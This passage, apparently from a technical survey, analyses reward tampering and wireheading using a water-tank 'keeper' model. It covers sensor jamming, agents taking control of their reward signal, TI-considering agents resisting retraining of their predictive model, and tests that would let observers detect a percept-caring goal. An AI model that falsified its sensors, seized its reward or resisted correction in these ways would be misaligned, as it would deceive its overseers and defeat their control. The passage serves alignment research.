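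Thornton objects that agents could do almost anything to reduce surprise, depending on their models. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, where a pink blob appears in the corner of their images. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the image. The second does nothing, because it expects images to consist of blobs. The third dislikes areas without texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select the model with the lowest average surprise for its environment. Clark replies that this still doesn't explain where many features of particular minds come from.

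Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that hunger would not necessarily drive an agent out of the room, because steadily growing hunger is easy to predict. If the explanation is instead that the agent predicts it won't stay in dark rooms, the theory can explain any behaviour by adding a matching prediction. They compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because doing so is its own reward, which the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised as either false or empty.

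Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that the relevant predictions are optimistic. For example, the body predicts an adequate supply of glucose even during a famine, and this prediction drives the animal to look for food. The agent's confidence in a prediction determines whether it changes the world to fit the prediction or gives the prediction up.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply that a room with a nutrient drip and a thermostat would meet all the body's expectations, yet people would still want to leave. Optimistic predictions could also include seeing friends or going on hikes, but these are optimistic only for people who want such things, and the theory was meant to replace wants with predictions. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem for the theory. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out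 may ask friends to intervene, but according to the theory, the prediction should push them to drink.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) defend the theory differently in *Curious Inferences*. Leaving the room increases prediction errors at first, but what the agent learns outside improves its later predictions. They argue that an agent minimising expected free energy will therefore seek new experiences. Unlike the appeal to expectations, this reply gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors accurate, because it would learn nothing about the world from an illusion it had made itself. Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues don't specify how far ahead the agent looks. They add that people replay favourite songs and terminally ill people take trips they have always wanted to take, although neither does much for later predictions.

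The defence also depends on which quantity the agent minimises. Seth and colleagues maintain that the value of information follows naturally from the mathematics. But *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), which Millidge also co-wrote, shows that free energy can be extended into the future more directly than expected free energy does, and that this more direct extension has no term that rewards information. Expected free energy has one because its definition in effect subtracts the expected information gain. An agent that minimised the more direct extension would have no built-in curiosity to counter the appeal of a favourable false reading.

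## What if the agent misunderstands its own sensor, or forgets that it tampered?

So far, the keepers have known how the gauge works and remembered what they did to it. An agent that misunderstands its sensor or forgets its own tampering can rely on false readings, or even produce them, while caring only about the state of the world.

### Why an agent needs a bridge hypothesis

An agent can learn from a reading only if it has a bridge hypothesis, an assumption about how likely that reading is in each possible state of the world.

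Some idealised theories of learning need no assumption about how readings arise, because they place the learner outside the world. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the example of Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. On every turn, a predictor receives one bit, 0 or 1, from an environment that could be any computer program. It weighs the possible programs as AIXI does, starting with a higher probability for simpler ones. Each program's output is a sequence of readings, so the predictor needs no further assumption about where readings come from. AIXI adds actions but remains outside its environment, which can affect it only through its readings.

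A real agent's sensors, memory and processor are physical objects that other things can heat, move or break. Soares uses the term *naturalized induction* for the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner, and considers it unsolved. One difficulty is that Solomonoff's predictor has to be larger than any environment it considers. If we restrict it to programs that run for at most *t* steps per turn, the predictor itself needs more than *t* steps, and so does any world that contains it. The predictor therefore gives its own existence a probability of zero. It is also unclear how to score such a learner. Soares asks whether it should get credit for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings easier to predict.

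Rob Bensinger defends explicit bridge hypotheses in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*. He imagines an artificial reasoner, Cai, that sees a sequence of colours and forms theories about the physical world behind them. Cai needs theories to have memories or expectations, and it needs colours to revise those theories. Without a bridge between the two, it would collect data and then throw the data away. Bensinger also considers the objection that an agent with a complete understanding of physics would need no bridge, because it would know that its perceptions are physical events too. He replies that even if there is only one physical world, no single way of representing it has to be best for every purpose.

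Some readers of the post suggested giving the agent a built-in model of reality that already includes the bridging rules, or having it represent each perception directly as a change in its model of the world. But the agent would still need a rule for which change goes with which perception, so these designs seem to relocate the bridge hypothesis instead of removing it.

Bensinger accepts that bridge hypotheses are risky. Rules that suit an agent's present hardware might fail if its visual system expanded onto new hardware. Neither the agent nor its designers are likely to foresee every such case, so he hopes for an agent that quickly corrects a bridge hypothesis when its predictions fail. But a complete bridge hypothesis should also cover the conditions in which the agent receives no readings at all, such as death, and an agent that is wrong about those cannot learn from its mistake.

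### A keeper who takes the needle for the water

Suppose that a world-caring keeper believes the gauge needle *is* the water level. On this view, the tank leaks whenever the needle is at "low" and holds whenever it is at "normal". The keeper still gets 10 for a tank that holds and still pays 3 for a repair. It can also jam the needle at "normal" for a cost of *c*, and expects the following:

| First reading | Waiting | Repairing | Jamming |
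|---|---|---|---|
| "normal" | 10 | 7 | 10 − *c* |
| "low" | 0 | 7 | 10 − *c* |

After a "low" reading, the keeper jams the gauge whenever that costs less than the repair, and thinks it has filled the tank. In 100 typical episodes it jams the gauge 26 times, and the tank is leaking in 18 of them. The gauge also fails to detect 2 other leaks, so the tank holds in only 80 episodes. The keeper believes it gets 10 − 0.26*c* per episode, but it actually gets 8 − 0.26*c*. It would get 9.02 with the correct bridge hypothesis, and 8 even with no gauge.

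The mistaken keeper will pay up to 3 to jam the gauge after "low", and nothing after "normal". A percept-caring keeper with a perfect gauge would pay the same. An observer who saw only these prices could not tell whether a keeper wants a favourable reading, or wants a sound tank and mistakes the reading for the tank's condition.

Ordinary use of the gauge can expose the mistake. If the keeper sees "normal" and waits, there is about a 12% chance that the second reading is "low". The keeper's hypothesis rules this out, because waiting leaves the tank as it was. This contradiction occurs in 9% of all episodes, so the keeper has about a 90% chance of meeting one within 25 episodes. It would then abandon its mistake if it had given the true sensor map any prior probability. But the mistake can survive if the designers have prevented the keeper from revising the bridge hypothesis, or if the keeper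 can explain the contradiction another way, perhaps by supposing that the tank has just started leaking. The mistake would last longer with a perfect gauge, because the two readings would differ only if the keeper repaired the tank or jammed the gauge, and the keeper expects either action to produce "normal".

A little doubt about the needle hypothesis may be enough to stop the keeper from jamming. Suppose that after "low" the keeper gives probability *q* to the needle hypothesis and the rest to the true sensor map. Jamming is then worth 3.08 + 6.92*q* − *c*, and a repair is still worth 7. Even if *c* is zero, the keeper prefers jamming to repair only when *q* is above 0.57.

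The keeper's mistake can also be described as a failure to attach its goal to the right thing. Soares calls this problem *ontology identification*. He imagines an agent whose task is to create diamond, precisely defined as carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four others. The agent's model of the universe might be based on quantum mechanics and contain nothing labelled "atom", so something must determine which parts of the model count as atoms. The correspondence may be complicated and have many borderline cases. Hibbard's designers faced a simpler version of this problem when they had to refer to a hidden variable before the agent had learned a model.

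Soares points out that defining the goal in terms of readings would not help, because an agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces could put a photograph of them in front of its camera. An agent with a goal about the world would have no reason to use the photograph just to get that reading, but it would still have a reason to use it if it mistook the picture for real people.

### Learning what someone wants from corrupt evidence

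An agent can also misread evidence about its own goal. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a human knows how good each outcome is, and an agent tries to infer this from the human's actions. Some researchers thought such an agent would have no reason to seek false readings, because its readings are only evidence about the human's preferences.

The opposing argument comes from *CIRL Wireheading* (tom4everitt, 2017), a post by the Everitt who co-wrote the papers on reward tampering. The post uses *wireheading* to mean being in a state where the observed reward differs from the true one. By this definition, an agent can wirehead without intending to deceive itself.

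The post's example has a clean state, where the agent observes the human's actions correctly, and a corrupt state, where it does not. The agent can move to either state at will, or let the human act. In the clean state, both of the human's possible actions have the same effect, so the agent cannot learn from the human's choice which state is better. The human prefers the clean state, so in the corrupt state they take the action meant to lead back to it, but the agent sees the other action. Because the agent assumes that its observations are accurate unless it has evidence otherwise, it concludes that the human prefers the corrupt state. Once it has finished learning, it always chooses the action that keeps it there.

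More observations of the same kind would not help. Suppose the agent initially thinks the human is equally likely to prefer either state, and that there is a 10% chance its observations in the corrupt state are always reversed. It would be certain to see the same behaviour if the human preferred the corrupt state and the observations were accurate, or if the human preferred the clean state and the observations were reversed. The agent therefore remains 90% confident that the human prefers the corrupt state, whether it has seen the human act once or a thousand times.

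An agent could instead wait for several sources of evidence before trusting its estimate of a state's value. In the post, tom4everitt accepts that this may help somewhat, but points out that a cluster of corrupt states could support one another's false evidence.

One commenter objected that the example depends on the agent having options that the human lacks. The agent can move from the clean state to the corrupt one, but the human can't, so the human's choices in the clean state never show a preference between the two. If both had the same options, the commenter argued, the agent's false belief about the corrupt state would not matter. The reply was that the example still works if the agent enters the corrupt state by chance, as long as it can then force itself to stay and the human's actions in the clean state still reveal nothing about the corrupt one.

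The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to the false observation. If the human always acts on their true preferences and the agent always sees those actions correctly, the agent will learn the right values. Armstrong thought it more natural to drop the first assumption than the second. For example, a simple automated system might act in the human's place in the corrupt state, and the agent might mistake it for the human. In reply, tom4everitt accepted that drugs or propaganda could also make a human act against their preferences, and that much the same model would cover such cases. He preferred a sensory error because he wanted an example in which the agent deceives itself. He argued that such errors are plausible because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it.

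Neither objection shows that using readings only as evidence is enough to protect an agent. The agent also needs a roughly correct idea of how its evidence arises. Everitt and colleagues (2021) note that an agent of this kind never observes the human's true preferences, so it can't learn from data how those preferences lead to the evidence it receives. Its designers have to specify the connection. They often assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better action. That assumption doesn't describe evidence the agent has tampered with, because false evidence need not resemble the choices of a roughly rational person.

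They also describe a design that avoids this problem. The agent predicts which reward function its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and pursues that reward function. In their gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have rewarded it for diamonds, so it collects diamonds, and it gains nothing by manipulating the user's actual instructions. This works only if the agent can learn how users give instructions, and if users would give them in the same way under the safe policy as under the agent's actual one. The agent might also ignore a sensible correction because the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

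### Two explanations for the same reward

In the example of the box and the camera, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne call the model that links reward to the box μ<sub>dist</sub>, for "distal", and the model that links it to the camera μ<sub>prox</sub>, for "proximal". Past rewards fit both models, so the agent may have a reason to find out which is right.

A variation on the tank example shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose an owner pays a keeper after each episode without saying what the payment is for. The gauge is perfect, and the keeper has always received 10 when the tank was sound and the second reading was "normal". On μ<sub>dist</sub> the owner pays for a sound tank, and on μ<sub>prox</sub> for a "normal" reading. If the keeper repairs every leaking tank, it expects 9.40 per episode on either model.

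After a "low" reading, the keeper can test the models by jamming the gauge, which we can suppose costs nothing, and seeing whether the owner pays. If μ<sub>dist</sub> is right, the keeper loses the 7 it would have made by repairing the tank. If μ<sub>prox</sub> is right, it saves 3 at once, and by jamming the gauge after every later "low" it gains an average of 0.60 in each remaining episode. Let *p* be the keeper's probability for μ<sub>prox</sub>, and *N* the number of episodes still to come. The test is worthwhile if

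*p* > 7/(10 + 0.6*N*).

In the last episode, *p* must exceed 0.7. With 100 episodes left, it need only exceed 0.1, and with 1,000, about 0.01. A keeper with many episodes left should therefore run the test even if it thinks μ<sub>prox</sub> is very unlikely.

If the owner turns out to pay for a sound tank, the keeper can then ask about the next link in the chain, whether the payment arrives because the tank is sound or because a clerk has written "sound" in a ledger. For an agent whose reward arrives as a physical signal, the last link is that signal, and no test there can refute μ<sub>prox</sub>.

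Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how it receives its reward. They make six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its unknown environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no large prior bias against μ<sub>prox</sub>.
- A test between the models costs little, according to both of them.
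- If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- An advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in a game if winning is possible.

The last two assumptions are about whether the agent could take control of its reward when people try to prevent it, and the others are about whether it would want to.

An agent could well have a large bias against μ<sub>prox</sub> if its world is simple. If it has only ever seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is a much shorter theory than one that also describes a computer and the memory cell that stores the result. Cohen accepts this, but argues that an agent doing practical work must already model the physical world, so a theory about the physical source of its reward would add little complexity. A test may also not be worthwhile for an agent that cares only about the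 near future, such as a keeper in its last episode. An agent that has stopped learning would gain nothing from a test.

Some critics reject the assumption that the agent wants reward. They argue that training by reward shapes what an agent does, but that the agent might understand where reward comes from and still not pursue it. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation, and refuse it because taking it would change what he wants. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. If an agent has fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, it has to find out what produces reward in each game and then do that. His critics answer that people learn new games by starting with expectations about what counts as success and adjusting them. Cohen's example shows that an agent may need to use reward as a clue to what counts as success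 in an unfamiliar task, but it gives less reason to think that the agent would prefer reward to success once it understood the task.

### Agents whose reward depends on their beliefs

If an agent can't observe the state directly, its designers could base its reward on what it believes about the state, an idea Everitt and colleagues develop from Hibbard's work. The agent summarises its past readings and actions in a *belief state*, such as a probability for each possible condition of the tank, and the reward function takes this as input. The readings then affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes.

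What protects such an agent from fooling itself is that its belief state also reflects its own actions. Suppose the keeper's reward is 10 times its final probability that the tank holds, minus any costs. It sees "low", jams the gauge and then sees "normal". Its final belief depends on what it remembers:

| What the keeper remembers | Probability that the tank holds | Reward before the cost of jamming |
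|---|---|---|
| The "low" reading and the jam | 0.31 | 3.08 |
| The "low" reading but not the jam | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| Neither | 0.97 | 9.73 |

A keeper that remembers everything learns nothing from the second reading, because it knows the gauge would have read "normal" whatever the tank's condition. Repairing the tank is worth 7 and jamming the gauge is worth at most 3.08, so the keeper repairs the tank. If the keeper forgets that it jammed the gauge, the two readings cancel out and its confidence that the tank is sound returns to 0.80. If it also forgets the first reading, it becomes almost certain that the tank is sound.

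Forgetting can therefore create a reason to tamper, but only for a keeper who values what it will later believe. If this keeper knew that it would forget the jam but remember a repair, it would jam the gauge at any cost below 1. If it knew that it would also forget the first reading, that limit would rise to 2.73. A world-caring keeper would gain nothing from the false confidence and would want to leave itself a note about the jam.

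The note can matter even if the tampering was innocent. Suppose someone jams the gauge at "normal" for maintenance before the first reading, and the world-caring keeper forgets. When a repair costs 3, forgetting makes no difference, because the keeper would wait anyway without a working gauge. When a repair costs 1, a keeper who remembered the jam would repair the tank every time and get 9. The forgetful keeper trusts the gauge, so it waits and expects 9.73, but it gets 8 on average.

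### When the agent's model changes

The agent's *predictive model* turns its history into a belief state, so changing the model can have the same effect as a false reading. Everitt and colleagues point out that two models can represent the same belief in opposite ways. For example, 90% confidence in the first of two states might be (0.9, 0.1) in one model and (0.1, 0.9) in the other. Suppose the keeper's reward is 10 times the first number, which stands for the probability that the tank holds. If retraining swaps the two numbers, the same reward function will give the keeper the most reward when it is sure that the tank leaks.

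They consider two ways for an agent to plan when its model might change. Both kinds of agent judge future events using their present model, but they predict their own later choices differently. A *TI-considering* agent takes into account that its later self will act on a changed model, while a *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its later self will still use the present one. TI stands for the time inconsistency that a changed model creates.

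According to their Claim 8, the TI-considering agent may have a reason to preserve its predictive model. In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from the agent's present action to its later model, then to its later choice, and then to the reward as its present model calculates it. A keeper of this kind might resist the retraining that would swap its two numbers, because it can foresee that its later self would let tanks leak. But it might accept the retraining if someone updated the reward function to match.

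Claim 9 is that the TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its predictive model. It assumes that its later choices will follow the present model, so no path leads from a changed model to its reward. The designers must also stop it from treating later models as information about the world. Such a keeper has no reason to take a pill that would make it confident in the tank, but it also has no reason to guard its model against damage, such as an update that would make it trust jammed readings.

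Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that the model and the beliefs it produces affect the outside world only through the agent's actions. Privacy would fail if, for example, engineers inspected the agent's beliefs and sent a repair crew whenever the agent thought the tank was leaking. The model would then affect the tank without any action by the agent, and the agent could have a reason to change the model.

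Even under these conditions, Claim 9 doesn't guarantee that the agent will do its task. The reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the function wrongly scores as success. The belief state must also contain the relevant facts. If designers train the predictive model only to forecast readings, it needs to track the tank only while some possible future reading depends on it. Once the gauge is permanently jammed at "normal", the model can forecast every reading perfectly without representing the tank.

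This problem does not arise in the gridworld where an agent can tape fake diamonds to its camera lens, because the agent can later remove the fakes and see clearly again. A model that forecasts what the agent will then see has to track the real diamonds. Everitt and colleagues add that designers can encourage an agent to keep its evidence clear by rewarding it only when its belief state shows that the task is complete. For instance, if the keeper received a reward of 10 only when it was at least 95% sure that the tank was sound, it could earn this by seeing "normal" on a working gauge or by making a repair. If it jammed the gauge after seeing "low" and remembered doing so, it would be only 31% sure.

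## Which behaviours separate the two agents, and which do not?

Either goal can lead an agent to care for a sensor or to neglect it. An observer can tell the two keepers apart only in situations where their goals lead to different choices. The table shows what each keeper does in eleven situations. Unless otherwise noted, a repair costs 3, the gauge is right 9 times in 10, and any fault or change affects both readings.

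| Situation | World-caring keeper | Percept-caring keeper |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge is stuck at "low" | pays up to 1.02 to free it | pays up to 8.06 to free it |
| An outsider wants to make the readings random | pays up to 1.02 to prevent it | pays up to 3.06 to prevent it |
| A backup gauge is for sale | pays up to 0.09 | pays up to 0.13 |
| The keeper is unsure how the gauge works | studies it | studies it |
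| After "low", the keeper can jam the gauge at "normal" for 5 | refuses | refuses |
| The gauge is stuck at "normal" | pays up to 1.02 to free it | pays up to 1.94 to leave it stuck |
| After a repair, the keeper can make the second reading perfect | pays nothing | pays up to 1 |
| A repair costs 1, and the keeper can remove either false alarms or missed leaks | removes missed leaks | removes false alarms |
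| A separate display gives the second reading, and jamming it is free | leaves the display alone and still pays up to 1.02 to keep the gauge working | jams the display and pays nothing for the gauge |
| A keeper who took the needle for the water learns how the gauge works | stops jamming it | goes on jamming it |
| No repair is possible, and a perfect gauge is for sale | pays nothing | pays up to 0.60 |

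The keepers act alike in the first five situations, although their prices differ, and they act differently in the other six.

### Care that either keeper would take

A gauge stuck at "low" gives the world-caring keeper no information, so freeing it is worth the usual 1.02. Freeing it is worth about eight times as much to the percept-caring keeper, because otherwise the second reading would be "low" whatever the keeper did. An agent's eagerness to repair a sensor is therefore not evidence that it cares about the world.

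Both keepers would also lock the door against an outsider who wanted to make the readings random. If the outsider wanted to jam the gauge at "normal", only the world-caring keeper would lock it. So an observer who sees an agent guarding its sensors needs to know what the intruders would have done to the sensors to tell which kind of agent it is.

Both keepers benefit from a backup gauge that they read before choosing. It helps in the 9% of episodes when the main gauge reads "low" and the backup reads "normal". The two readings cancel out, so the probability of a leak returns to 0.2 and either keeper saves the cost of a repair. Studying the gauge also helps both keepers, since neither can interpret "low" without knowing how often the gauge errs. While studying it, the percept-caring keeper may also learn how to jam it. Even deliberate falsification can be a form of study, as it was for Hibbard's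 agent during training.

Checking whether the agent responds to the tank does not separate the two agents either. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues say that an item has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy would respond to some change in it. If an experimenter secretly drills a hole in the tank, the gauge will probably read "low" and either keeper will make a repair.

A refusal to tamper is evidence about an agent's goal only if a percept-caring agent would have accepted the offer. After "low", the percept-caring keeper will pay up to 4 to jam the gauge, so a refusal at a price of 3.50 would be evidence against a percept-caring goal, but a refusal at 5 would not be evidence either way. In practice the agent also weighs what it expects to lose if someone catches it, which an observer may not know.

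Everitt and colleagues (2019) point out that an agent can want to influence the same item both for information and for direct control. This makes ordinary maintenance hard to interpret. Both keepers want an accurate gauge to guide their choices, but the percept-caring keeper also wants a favourable one to score well. Most of the tests that separate the keepers remove one of these reasons or make them favour different actions.

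### A gauge stuck at "normal"

Suppose that before the first reading, the keeper finds the gauge stuck at "normal" and someone offers to free it. The world-caring keeper will give up as much as 1.02 to have it freed. The percept-caring keeper gets 10 if the gauge stays stuck and expects 8.06 if it works, so it will give up as much as 1.94 to keep it stuck. An observer who can't measure these amounts can still see whether the keeper wants the gauge freed. The test also works on agents that would never break a sensor themselves, because they only have to decide whether to correct a fault that gives them favourable readings.

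A percept-caring keeper can pass this test if it needs the information for something else. If its owner would dismiss it over a dry tank, as in the earlier example, it will give up as much as 0.66 to free the gauge. A reward-seeking agent that has to watch for threats to its own survival can pass for a similar reason.

A world-caring keeper can fail if repairs are so cheap or so expensive that the reading would not affect its choice. A keeper that mistakes the needle's reading for the water level may also fail, because it believes the tank can't leak while the needle is stuck at "normal". If it expects to see "low" in 26% of episodes and to pay 3 for a repair each time, it will pay up to 0.78 to leave the needle stuck.

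### Readings that arrive too late to use

After the last choice, a better reading can't help the tank, so the world-caring keeper will pay nothing for one. The percept-caring keeper will pay up to 1 to make the second reading perfect after a repair, and up to 0.95 after seeing "normal" and waiting. Its interest in accuracy depends on the truth being favourable. After a repair, it will pay the same amount for a gauge jammed at "normal". If the first reading was "low" and no repair was possible, the tank is probably leaking, and this keeper will pay up to 0.38 to stop someone from making the second reading perfect.

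A variation on the test needs no payments. Before the keeper chooses, the experimenter announces that the second reading will be random. A percept-caring keeper that would have repaired the tank now waits, because a repair can't improve a random reading. The world-caring keeper still repairs the tank.

The test works only if the agent believes it has no more choices to make. If the tank stays in use, tonight's last reading can inform tomorrow's first decision, so a keeper that cares about the actual state of the tank may give something up to get it. An agent that values information for its own sake, as in active inference, may do the same even when no decision depends on the result.

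The test also does not distinguish a keeper that cares about the world from one that wants to *believe* that the tank holds. Suppose the second keeper's utility is 10 times its final probability that the tank is sound. Its expected probability after a reading equals its present one, however accurate the gauge is. So it would give up nothing for a more accurate gauge, just like the first keeper.

### Which errors the agent corrects

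When a reading counts towards a percept-caring agent's goal but doesn't guide its choices, the agent wants to correct false alarms and leave missed leaks uncorrected. But maintenance usually affects readings that also guide choices. The agent then has some reason to correct missed leaks too, because a leak that the first reading misses is likely to produce a "low" second reading. The table shows the value of each correction when it applies to both readings.

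| Repair cost | World-caring: remove false alarms | World-caring: remove missed leaks | Percept-caring: remove false alarms | Percept-caring: remove missed leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.22 | 0.10 |

When a repair costs 3, both keepers care more about false alarms. If each correction cost 0.20, both would correct only the errors that look bad, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the world-caring keeper was protecting its score. When a repair costs 1, only the world-caring keeper's priorities reverse. One-sided corrections, like the choice between lopsided gauges, are hard to interpret until the observer knows how much loss each error causes.

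A keeper of either type can double-check bad news and accept good news at once, a pattern people often suspect is bias. Suppose the keeper can buy one more independent reading before choosing. When a repair costs 3, the world-caring keeper will pay up to 0.35 for it after "low" and nothing after "normal", because a "low" following a "normal" would only return the probability of a leak to 0.2, which is too low to justify a repair. When a repair costs 1, a probability of 0.2 is high enough, so the keeper will pay up to 0.12 to check a "normal" reading and nothing to check a "low" one. The percept-caring keeper would pay different amounts, but it checks the same readings at both repair costs.

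### A display that only keeps score

An owner can separate the keeper's two uses for a reading by installing a new display that is as accurate as the old gauge. The gauge still gives the first reading, and the display gives the second. The world-caring keeper ignores the display and will still pay up to 1.02 to keep the gauge working.

If the percept-caring keeper can't reach the display, it will give up as much as 0.66 to keep the gauge working. Once it can jam the display without giving anything up, the gauge is worth nothing to it. The observer can therefore watch whether the keeper touches the display and whether it stops looking after the gauge when it no longer needs it.

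A world-caring keeper may have reason to jam the display if someone else acts on it. Suppose the owner drains the tank whenever the display reads "low", which makes the tank worthless. After a repair, there is a one-in-ten chance that a false alarm will ruin a sound tank, so the world-caring keeper will pay up to 1 to jam the display at "normal", the same amount as the percept-caring keeper. To avoid confusing the two, the experimenter must use a display that nobody acts on, and the keeper must know that nobody acts on it.

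A percept-caring agent can also go undetected because the experimenter has chosen the wrong display. The agent may care about a number that someone copies from the display into a ledger, in which case it may alter the ledger and leave the display alone.

### Explaining the gauge

A world-caring keeper who mistakes the gauge's needle for the water itself will pay up to 3 to jam the gauge after it reads "low". A percept-caring keeper with the same false belief will pay the same amount, because both expect a repair to produce "normal" for certain, and jamming saves the cost of the repair.

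After an explanation of how the gauge works, the world-caring keeper will no longer give up anything to jam it, because it has learned that jamming does nothing for the tank. The percept-caring keeper learns that a repaired tank may still read "low", so the most it will give up to jam the gauge rises from 3 to 4.

The explanation has to change what the agent believes. If designers have fixed the bridge hypothesis of a world-caring keeper, it will go on jamming the gauge, and the observer will misjudge its goal. If such a keeper can revise its hypothesis, enough doubt will stop it, even if it isn't certain that the hypothesis is false.

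Explaining the gauge may also stop an agent that cares about its percepts, if the explanation reveals that the observers know about the jamming and are likely to notice it. One precaution is to tell the agent beforehand that its observers know about the jamming, without explaining the gauge. If the agent stops then, fear of being caught accounts for this better than a corrected mistake does.

### What the price of accuracy depends on

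The world-caring keeper pays for accuracy when better information could improve a decision. The percept-caring keeper also pays to avoid unfavourable errors in the score. The table shows the most each would pay to replace the 90% gauge with a perfect one.

| Situation | World-caring keeper | Percept-caring keeper |
|---|---|---|
| A repair costs 3 | 0.38 | 1.34 |
| A repair costs 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
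| No repair is possible | 0 | 0.60 |
| No repair is possible and 80% of tanks leak | 0 | pays up to 0.60 to keep the 90% gauge |

When repairs are very cheap, both keepers repair the tank every time. The world-caring keeper then has little use for a better gauge, but the percept-caring keeper still wants one because the existing gauge gives a false alarm after one repair in ten. When most tanks leak and nobody can repair them, the existing gauge's errors usually show a leaking tank as sound, so the percept-caring keeper wants to keep those errors.

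An observer can't tell the two keepers apart from a single price. A world-caring keeper for whom everything was worth 3.5 times as much would pay about 1.34 for a perfect gauge when a repair cost 10.5, just as the percept-caring keeper does in the first row. The observer needs to see how the price changes when the decision or the chance of a bad reading changes.

Even then, a world-caring keeper may have uses for the reading that the observer doesn't know about, such as deciding whether to order water from elsewhere. The prices people offer can also fit neither pattern, as they did for the subjects who bid for warning signals in Ugarov and colleagues' experiment. Everitt and colleagues note in their posts on causal foundations that comparing an agent's utility with and without an observation makes sense only if the agent adapts to the difference. An agent that acts from habit may keep paying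 for a reading long after it stops being useful.

### Splitting the decision into two copies

An agent may affect a sensor without wanting to. If every repair jolted the needle, for example, the world-caring keeper would disturb the gauge often and have no interest in doing so. To separate wanted effects from side effects, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*. They imagine an agent with two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through some item *X*, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the agent's expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X*. In symbols, every optimal policy must satisfy

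*E*[*U*<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub> | *o*] ≠ *E*[*U* | *o*],

where *o* is what the agent has observed and *d* is the changed decision for the first copy. The left side is the expected utility if *X* takes the value that *d* would give it, while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision.

One example is a system that recommends posts and gets its utility from clicks. A post can affect clicks directly and by changing the user's opinions. To isolate the second effect, we compare the clicks a post gets with the clicks it would get if the user had the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the numbers differ, the system has an incentive to influence opinions. The designers can remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences.

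For the tank, suppose the first reading is "low" and jamming the gauge lowers utility by 2. The percept-caring keeper's best choice is to jam, which gives an expected utility of 8. If we change the copy that acts only through the gauge from "jam" to "wait", the keeper still loses 2 and the tank's state is still uncertain, but the gauge works, and expected utility falls to 1.46. So this keeper has an instrumental control incentive on the gauge. The world-caring keeper's best choice is a repair, which gives an expected utility of 7. Changing the same copy to "jam" leaves this at 7, because the loss of 2 from jamming depends on the other copy.

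The same method shows when the percept-caring keeper has an incentive to control the tank. With the gauge jammed, repairing the tank would not change the second reading, so the keeper has no such incentive. If jamming carries a penalty of 5, the keeper's best choice is a repair, worth 6, and undoing only the repair's effect on the tank would lower that to 0.46. Changing the penalty for jamming is therefore enough to create or remove this incentive.

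Nobody can actually split a keeper's decision, and the calculation requires the keeper's utility function, which is what an observer is trying to find out. Everitt and colleagues also describe a related test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that is easier to run. The test is whether the agent would act differently if its decision could not influence the item. An experimenter could bolt a cover over the gauge and make sure the keeper knows that jamming no longer works. The percept-caring keeper, which would have jammed the gauge for 2, now repairs the tank, while the world-caring keeper repairs it with or without the cover.

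Both tests lead to the same condition on a causal influence diagram, a path of arrows from the decision through the item to utility. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it must already know what causes what.

Other agents can also mislead the observer. In an *actor-critic* system, the actor chooses actions to get good scores from the critic, which tries to predict reward accurately. By the formal definition, the actor has no incentive to control the reward, because its utility is the critic's score. But the critic adapts to what happens, so the actor behaves as if it wanted reward. Similarly, a keeper that wants only good marks from a careful inspector may behave as if it cared about the tank.

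### Why behaviour alone can't identify a goal

An agent's choices will always fit some goal that concerns only readings and actions, however many tests it takes. A deterministic policy prescribes one action for each history of readings and actions. For any such policy, we can define a utility function that gives a complete history 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, which is the maximum.

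Applying this to the world-caring keeper's policy, including what it does in all eleven situations in the table, gives an agent that frees a gauge stuck at "normal", ignores the display and pays nothing for late readings. Its utility still depends only on readings and actions, not on the tank. It isn't percept-caring in the usual sense, though, because no reading is better for it than another.

An observer can reject such a goal only by making a further assumption, usually that the agent's goal is simple. The rule "10 if the tank holds, less 3 for a repair" is short, while a list of the right action for every history soon becomes very long. By its tenth choice, the keeper has seen 19 readings, which could have come in 524,288 different sequences.

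Simplicity is less decisive than this suggests. The rule "1 for acting as a world-caring keeper would" describes the same list in a few words, so it is only slightly more complicated than the goal it imitates. An observer who only wants to predict the agent can ignore the difference, because both rules lead to the same behaviour in every situation. The rules "10 if the tank holds" and "10 if the second reading is 'normal'" are about equally short, so the observer still needs the tests to decide between them.

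Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, so nobody can recover both from behaviour without further assumptions. For example, the keeper that mistakes the needle for the water sets the same prices for jamming as a keeper that cares about its percepts and has a perfect gauge.

### Recovering an agent's model of the world

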